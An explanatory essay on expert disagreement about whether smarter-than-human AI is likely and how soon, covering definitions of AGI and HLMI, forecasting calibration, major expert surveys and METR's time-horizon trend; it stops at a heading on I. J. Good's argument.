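# Expert disagreement about whether smarter-than-human machine intelligence is likely, and how to judge whose opinion counts

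## The question in dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. From the start, some of its researchers have expected machines to match the human mind and then surpass it. In the 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that grand promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed. Those decades passed without it, but the expectation survived, and several large companies now say they mean to build machines that match or surpass the human mind.

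Informed people still disagree about whether machines will surpass human intelligence, and how soon. Most onlookers cannot settle the question themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. To do that, they need to know what each party is claiming and what would make someone's opinion on it credible.

Whether smarter-than-human machines are likely is a separate question from whether they would be good or bad for people, so someone can be sure they are coming and welcome them, or dread them and think them unlikely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that the question of whether AI will transform society at all comes first, although the argument about danger gets most of the attention.

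### Four claims

A person who says that superintelligence is coming may mean any or all of the following:

1. Smarter-than-human machines are possible.
2. They are likely this century.
3. They are likely within a few years.
4. Once built, they would transform the world quickly.

A proponent thinks smarter-than-human machines are likely, usually within years or a few decades. A sceptic denies at least one of the four claims, so two sceptics may have little in common. One may think the machines are impossible, and so must reject every forecast of their arrival. Another may doubt only that they are near, and still think a child born today will probably live to see them. The claim about rapid transformation is independent of the dates, because it concerns what would happen after the machines exist. Someone could expect them in 2080 and an unrecognisable world by 2085, or expect them next year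 but think they would change ordinary life slowly and unevenly.

The claims also call for different evidence. Whether anything non-biological can think is largely a question for philosophy and the sciences of the mind. Predicted dates depend on trends in the technology and how far one trusts them to continue. The speed of transformation is a question for economists and historians as much as engineers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. They also give reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. Software spreads almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself.

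Putting numbers on the steps shows how a vague disagreement breaks up. Around 2011 the physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, took an argument by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge and divided it into three events. A is the building of human-level AI within 100 years. B is the rapid and repeated self-improvement of that AI, to a level far beyond human intelligence. C is the enormous transformation of the world that follows. Since C requires B, and B requires A,

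P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Nielsen thought that nobody understood intelligence well enough to justify extreme confidence at any step. He suggested that a moderate person might put each of the first two factors between 0.2 and 0.8, and the last between 0.3 and 0.8. The lowest values multiply to about 0.01 and the highest to about 0.5, so two moderate people could differ by a factor of forty without either making a wild assumption. These ranges are Nielsen's own judgement and predate the AI boom of the 2010s. One of his readers pointed out that anyone who divides the path into more steps, and cautiously gives each a middling probability, will get a smaller product. Nielsen replied that this cannot happen if the numbers are consistent, since the finer steps must multiply back to the coarser one. That is correct, but people seldom check for consistency, so a long list of necessary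 steps can make any outcome look improbable.

Experts who seem to disagree are sometimes predicting different events. Suppose a computer scientist predicts "AGI by 2030" (AGI here means human-level AI) and an economist expects no major effect on employment before 2045. Sarma and colleagues use this pair to show that both may be right, because the computer scientist is dating the first existence of a capability and the economist is dating its effect on society. Deployment comes in between, as firms buy the technology and work out what to do with it. One way to check whether the two disagree is to ask both what they expect to see in 2035. If each describes capable machines and nearly normal employment figures, they agree. If the economist expects no such machines by then, they have a real dispute. Many disputes remain after this check. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training,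 in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

### Superintelligence, HLMI and AGI

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to wise judgement and original scientific work. The definition does not specify what a superintelligence is made of or whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. Bostrom notes that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. "Smarter-than-human machine intelligence" drops the word "much" and means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

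Survey designers coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and have defined it in two ways. Müller and Bostrom, who polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, wanted a phrase free of the associations of "human-level" or "singularity". They defined HLMI as a machine able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a much stricter definition, under which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to exclude tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This stricter definition is now the usual one.

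The stricter HLMI and superintelligence overlap but are not the same. "Every task" includes physical work, and one of the milestones in the same survey is installing the electrical wiring in a new house. A machine that outdid every living scientist but could not wire a house, or that cost more to run than the scientists, would be a superintelligence but not HLMI. Small changes of wording also change survey answers more than one would expect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would beat workers at every *task* and others when machines would beat them at every *occupation*. The two dates came out almost seventy years apart, although the questions sound nearly the same.

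Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the least settled of the terms. It roughly means AI about as capable as skilled people across most intellectual work, but everyone who uses the term decides how skilled those people are and how much of the work the AI must be able to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected several definitions. An early one, from 1997 work on international security, required a machine usable wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind proposed a scale of five levels in 2023. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and tests for it in ten areas drawn from the psychology of human intelligence.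 GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is effectively superintelligence.

The dispute mixes up how general a system is with how good it is, two qualities that George Musser (2026) separates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares mainly about generality can agree with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that AGI arrived with those models several years ago. Joscha Bach, who helped found AGI research, thinks it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

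In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. A forecast of when AGI will arrive also means little unless the forecaster defines the term. More evidence about what the models can do will not necessarily settle the dispute. When researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in a 2023 model, both sides largely agreed on what it had done but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Opponents can still agree on a definition. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the claims made for current AI, and Yoshua Bengio,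 one of the pioneers of the methods behind it, both signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### What "top thinker" can mean

People who appeal to authority on this subject tend to say that the top thinkers expect superintelligence, or that no serious thinker does. The phrase is as slippery as AGI. It can refer to:

- **General eminence**: a reputation for brilliance, earned in any field, by a Nobel prize or a celebrated book.
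- **Standing in AI research**: citations, prizes, and systems that other researchers build on.
- **A good forecasting record**: dated predictions, on whatever subject, that came out about as often as the forecaster said they would. Superforecasters are people whom researchers picked for unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.
- **Long study of this question**: years spent on whether and when machines will overtake people, whatever the person's trade.

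Eminence, standing in AI research, a strong forecasting record and long study of the question are each some reason to listen to a person, but each has limits. Eminence is evidence of ability but says little about what a person knows of AI. Established AI researchers know the technology, but, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents, they are experts in AI research and not in forecasting it. Superforecasters may know little more about AI than they can learn from a few weeks of reading. Those who have studied the question longest know the arguments best, but they include few people who thought the prospect absurd at the outset, because such people rarely spend ten years studying it.

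One person can qualify in more than one way. Geoffrey Hinton has both eminence and standing. Fisher and Severini note that he was the most cited researcher in computer science and cognitive science in 2023, and he has since won the Nobel prize in physics, though neither honour is a record of scored forecasts. Bostrom, a philosopher rather than an AI researcher, has been publishing on the timing of superintelligence since 1997.

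Anyone who quotes "the experts" has chosen among different senses of the term, perhaps without noticing, and the four groups that Müller and Bostrom polled show how much those senses can differ. The first was the hundred most cited authors in AI, who were senior and mostly technical. The second had attended conferences on AGI and believed that the field should pursue general intelligence directly. The third had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; its members mostly did no technical work and were often critical of large claims for easy progress. The fourth was the Greek national AI association. A few people belonged to more than one group. Asked which lines of research might contribute most to HLMI, 46 per cent of the AGI group named whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's structure into software, but none of the most cited authors did. The AGI group was also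 the largest, with 72 of the 170 replies, and its members typically gave earlier dates than the rest. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes this point in explaining why its own survey went to specialists in AI and robotics at large.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Anyone can score a forecasting record, which gives it an advantage over the other credentials. The first thing to check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them should happen. Most people are overconfident. Nielsen cites a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

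The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 95 per cent for something that never happens scores about 0.90.

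The score also rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance r and the forecaster states q, the score to expect is

(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals r, so exaggerating in either direction can only increase the penalty. The second term is the penalty for the event's own unpredictability.

A useful forecaster must distinguish likely events from unlikely ones as well as being calibrated. In a town where it rains on 20 days in every 100, one forecaster announces a 20 per cent chance of rain every morning. This is the base rate, the frequency with which events of that kind happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 80 per cent on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them; on the other 80 days this forecaster says 5 per cent, and it rains on 4. The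 second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but separates the wet days from the dry ones. The first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.07, where lower is better. These scores can be compared fairly only because both forecasters faced the same 100 days. The first forecaster's method would score very well in a desert because it rarely rains there.

The first smarter-than-human machine can arrive only once, and nothing like it has happened before, so there is no base rate. Unlike a series of daily rain forecasts, a single forecast of 30 per cent by 2040 cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated. Anyone who wants to use track records has to score people on smaller, nearer-term questions and then decide how much the results carry over to this one. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an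 event without precedent.

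## What surveys of experts show

Surveys can show what experts think and whether the few who appear in the news hold typical views, but not whether the experts are right. Pollsters have been asking AI specialists about human-level machines since at least 2009. The predicted arrival dates depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from their four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Each gave the years by which HLMI, in the survey's looser sense, would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For a 50 per cent chance, the median was 2050 among the hundred most cited authors and 2040 among people from the AGI conferences. The response rate was 65 per cent for the AGI group, 29 per cent for the most cited authors and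 10 per cent for the Greek association. The pooled results therefore overrepresent people who had already decided that general intelligence was worth pursuing.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely superintelligence was to follow HLMI within two years and within thirty. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance for two years and 75 per cent for thirty. The most cited authors gave 5 per cent and 50 per cent.

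### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, rather than to hand-picked groups. Of the roughly 20,000 people they contacted, 2,778 replied, making this the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. On their stricter definition, the pooled answers gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Answers to the same question had put the 50 per cent date at 2061 in 2016 and at 2060 in the summer of 2022. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

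The researchers calculated the year 2047 from the responses, and a typical respondent need not have named it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of three and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that they had to judge what shape of curve to fit and how to combine the curves. Averaging also hides how opinion divides. The pooled chance would be 10 per cent by 2027 if every respondent thought the event 10 per cent likely, or if one in ten was certain of it and the rest ruled it out. In this survey, the individual curves differ enormously. The narrow band of error around the pooled curve reflects the size of the sample and is not a sign of agreement.

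The survey also asked about AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that it would exist two years after HLMI and a 60 per cent chance that it would exist after thirty. Someone who agreed with the central answer to each question would expect HLMI around 2047 and think such AI somewhat more likely than not by 2077. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent in this group gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

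### Dates 69 years apart

Some respondents were asked when all *occupations*, rather than all tasks, would be automated. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. A job consists largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they could not take over, let alone for another 69 years. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the gap cannot come from a difference between two kinds of researcher. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

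Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possibilities. Respondents may not connect tasks and occupations as closely as the definitions do. A surgeon's job may seem to involve more than the sum of the things a surgeon does. The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the question about occupations did not. The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably name a later year than someone who goes straight to the general question. Question order seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap, though nobody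 has isolated its effect.

A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents were given a probability, such as 50 per cent, and named the year by which an event would reach it. The other half were given a year, usually ten, twenty or fifty years ahead, and estimated the probability that the event would happen by then. Someone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers either way, but people given years put the even chance of HLMI twice as far off as people given probabilities. One possible reason is that a person who doubts that HLMI will ever come can easily write "5 per cent in fifty years", but has no natural year to write beside "90 per cent".

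Grace and colleagues also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance each respondent's own area had covered during his or her career, and projected that rate forwards. The results, all from one population in one month, cover most of a century:

| What respondents estimated in October 2023 | Date obtained |
|---|---|
| Year in which HLMI reaches a given probability | about 2040 |
| Progress so far in their own area, projected to human level | about 2042 |
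| HLMI, both wordings pooled | 2047 |
| Probability of HLMI by a given year | about 2057 |
| Full automation of all occupations, both wordings pooled | 2116 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the projection is a median for particular areas of AI and the other dates are for an even chance. Still, 2047 and 2116 come from the same survey, so anyone who quotes one as the experts' date could have quoted the other. Grace and colleagues themselves conclude that if unimportant changes of wording move the answers so much, even the pooled answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

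The survey is better evidence of changes in opinion, because its wording stayed almost the same between rounds. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts also moved earlier for 21 of 32 narrower tasks and later for the other 11. The changes since 2016 are less consistent. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in 2016, even though their date for HLMI was earlier.

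### Doubts about current methods

Sceptics more often cite a poll with no question about when AGI would arrive. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published the answers of 475 people in its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Scaling up means training the same general kind of system with more data and computing power.

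This large majority against one route to AGI is evidence against the claim that the profession expects bigger language models to be enough. It doesn't show that three quarters of AI researchers think AGI is far away, though it is often read that way. A respondent could think that AGI needs one more invention and expect that invention next year. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. By then developers were also training models to work through problems at length before answering, which one researcher might call scaling and another a new method. The AAAI result is compatible with the even chance of HLMI by 2047 that Grace and colleagues found, since 24 years leaves a good deal of time for new methods.

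Researchers at University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 about their hopes, fears and values. According to Tech Brew (2025), they concluded that a few powerful people drown out a wide range of views. They also concluded that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the researchers closest to the technology are less certain about it. If so, confident company heads are a poor guide to opinion in the field. But uncertain researchers are not necessarily sceptics, since someone who will not rule out smarter-than-human machines arriving in either 2030 or 2100 disagrees about equally with confident proponents and confident sceptics.

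### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys question new people each time, so a change in the answers may only reflect a change in who replied. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to follow the same people for three years. The panel's experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, so "expert" is a broader category here than in the AI Impacts survey. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

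When the institute announced LEAP's first results, it mistakenly presented a forecast of the panel's opinion as the probability of an outcome. It had described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23 per cent would pick the rapid scenario, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

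A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Suppose one panelist is sure that opinion will split in 2030 and that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so spectacular that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both might write 23 per cent, even though the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

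Critics on an online forum raised the problem in November 2025, and the blogger titotal published a full analysis of it. One of the report's authors at first defended the format, saying that it lets the organisers reward accurate answers to a question that has no objective answer. In December the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its announcement, which now describe the 23 per cent as a forecast of what panelists will say. The data, which did not change, do not show how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

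The same critics objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher. A panelist who expected less had no lower option. The author replied that the question asked for the *best match*, so anyone expecting less could choose "slow", and added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. That reply is partly fair, but a scale that starts so high may still influence how much progress people consider normal.

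### LEAP's forecasts of AGI

The panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Such a system could fall short of superintelligence, because a 90th-percentile professional is not the best in the world.

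The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI in this sense exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047. This time panelists did state a probability, so the mistake of 2025 does not recur. But they were still forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does, or before.

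All these years assume that the panel agrees before 2100. Someone who held all the experts' median answers would give the event a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional probability must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, which happens in about 2057 if it rises in a straight line from 50 per cent in 2050 to 75 per cent in 2065. Quoting "2050" without the condition therefore makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Nor is the date proof that nothing will happen for decades, since the overall chance is already one in five by 2039.

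The announcement also defines the event inconsistently. A footnote describes it as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so a reader who relies on the footnote will think the forecast concerns something much closer to superintelligence.

LEAP's definition of AGI is in several ways less demanding than Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each job and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person. Yet LEAP's experts, answering two and a half years later, gave a slightly later year. This does not show that specialists had become more sceptical, because the surveys differ in other ways. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, the system must be on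 sale as well as feasible, and the panel must agree that it exists. An apparent trend in dates from different surveys mostly reflects differences between the questionnaires.

LEAP's real evidence of a trend comes from a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists answered it in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, in this wave, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individually, 74 per cent of respondents stayed within a point of their earlier answer, 15 per cent rose by more than a point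 and 11 per cent fell by more than a point. The question measured expected impact, so it does not show whether the same people had brought forward their dates for AGI.

The panel also forecast AI progress on software tasks, a question that will be settled much sooner. METR measures the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete with 80 per cent success, where length is the time a human expert would take. The median expert expected this to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the poll closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

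### Who replies

In 2023, 85 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not take the survey. A reader of Grace's illustrated summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive could be skewed in a similar way, since people who find the idea silly may ignore an invitation to discuss it. The effect could be large. If researchers who expected HLMI by 2047 had been twice as likely to reply as those who did not, an even split among the replies would mean that only a third of the people invited expected it by then.

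Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered such criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says that a response rate of 15 per cent is about normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26 per cent, but its results imply only about 10 per cent for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, and the University College London poll had a rate of 4 per cent. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to take part, which gave those with no special interest a reason to reply. Few people left after seeing the questions, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one reached the end.

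Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than the rest but replied at 84 per cent of the average rate, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier year. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the population surveyed, which limits how much their lower response rate can distort the results.

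Grace and colleagues' best check for selection bias uses answers about danger. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents, so people preoccupied with the risk did not produce that result. The comparison does not show whether people who expect HLMI early were more likely to reply. However, Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the survey. The same figure is a reason for less confidence in the forecasts, because more than nine in ten respondents had not thought extensively about the question.

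In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich objects that some of the survey's questions told respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher accepts. He is right that these questions, which ask whether HLMI would be good or bad, cannot show how many people doubt it will be built. The date of 2047 comes from a different question, where doubters could give a low probability for every year listed, at least in the half of the sample that was given years and asked for probabilities.

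Surveys of what researchers want are weak evidence of what they expect. A researcher may want AI development to slow because superintelligence seems close, or because present systems already help criminals and spread falsehoods. Sandle reported on 7 November 2026, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35 per cent chose somewhat or much slower. The two questions differ too much for their results to show whether opinion changed.

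### Polls taken before the autumn of 2026

Every poll described here that asked about dates or about routes to AGI closed before the autumn of 2026, when AI systems proved several of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics. The most recent, LEAP's eighth wave, had closed by mid-May. Grace ran her survey again in 2024, but the results had not appeared by October 2025.

The timing matters because researchers had expected mathematics to be one of AI's later achievements. Respondents in 2023 thought AI would write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Researchers who gave a distant date for HLMI because they thought original mathematics was decades away now have a strong reason to revise it. Those who gave a distant date because they thought robots would take decades to learn to wire a house have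 much less reason to do so. The surveys do not show how many respondents had each reason.

One small group of forecasters has since published earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it couldn't have both. In August, even the member of the group with the earliest dates had given this only an even chance before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The group is half a dozen professional AI forecasters whose dates were already early, so their change of mind doesn't measure opinion among the thousands who answer surveys. But it does show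 how far people who follow the evidence closely can move in three months, and LEAP's forecasts of AGI are already six months old.

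## The case that smarter-than-human machines are likely, and near

Polls report what people expect, but the reasons for expecting it need judging on their own. Proponents differ over details, and most would accept an argument along these lines:

1. Human brains are physical objects and they are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nothing known about physics or computation makes the human level a ceiling.
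3. The measured ability of AI systems has risen for years as companies have put more computing power and research into them, and the investment continues.
4. AI now does part of the work of AI research, so each generation of systems can help people build the next one sooner.
5. Machines will therefore probably outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual work, and unless something interrupts the trend they will do so within years.

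Many proponents add that such machines would transform the world almost at once. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats this as separate from the claim that the machines are likely and near.

### Brains and the human ceiling

The argument from brains is a good argument, but only for the claim that smarter-than-human machines are possible. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that thinking depends on something no machine could have, such as an immaterial soul or a property of living tissue that engineers could never reproduce. Few people in the current dispute claim this. Even Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, thinks a responsible sceptic should not assume that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that machines could not replicate.

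A separate argument is that human intelligence is not a ceiling for machines. Evolution produced a brain that was good enough for survival, runs on about 20 watts and consists of cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. Engineers do not have to keep to those limits. They can also copy a trained system in minutes, whereas every human expert has to learn from scratch. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, and its successors soon became much stronger than any person. This shows that progress need not stall when a machine reaches the human level, although Go is a narrow skill and the result does not prove that general intelligence can go as far beyond that level.

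None of this shows when smarter-than-human machines will arrive. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, but physicists have been trying to build a fusion power station for more than seventy years. The argument from brains was as sound in 1955, when McCarthy and Minsky wrote their proposal, as it is now. Anyone who thinks the machines are near needs evidence about the rate of progress.

### METR's time horizon

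The evidence that proponents cite most often is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete. LEAP's panel forecast it for 80 per cent success, but the figure people usually quote is for 50 per cent. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the usual version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

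P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon: if *b* is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only one hour.

METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. David Rein, one of the researchers behind the measure, discusses the figure in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). It does not mean that the model worked for nearly five hours, since it may have needed far less time, or that it could take over any five hours of a programmer's day.

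The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams. Proponents find this striking because, at either rate, the horizon would soon reach a full working year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 414 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, so reaching it takes log₂(414) ≈ 8.7 doublings. Counting from the start of 2026, models would get there in late 2028 if the horizon doubled every four months, and in early 2031 if it doubled every seven. These dates are little more than two years apart, while answers to surveys differ by decades. Even if the starting horizon were overestimated tenfold, the faster trend would make up the difference in 13 months.

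Some proponents expect the doublings to speed up. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an AI that has learned the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks should be able to manage one of several months. People seem to work this way, since someone who can run a six-month project seldom needs a new kind of intelligence to run a twelve-month one.

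The calculation assumes that the trend continues, and that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the second assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it does not always hold. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relation is close to the one METR assumed, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

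A more serious limit is that METR can score a task automatically only if success is easy to check, which is not true of much valuable work. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

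Ordinary work inside AI companies gives much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI with an estimate, based on benchmark scores, of what METR's measure would show. The estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. If both figures doubled every four months, the internal one would lag by about 28 months, and the proponents' conclusion would still hold, but with later dates. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.

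Most other measures of general capability also show that progress has sped up. The research group Epoch AI found that the change came at about the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures, based on unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. On that test, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The overall trend is good evidence that smarter-than-human machines are likely this century, because even much slower progress would have decades to continue. It is weaker evidence that they are a few years away, since that depends on whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to other tasks.

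### I. J. Good's argument

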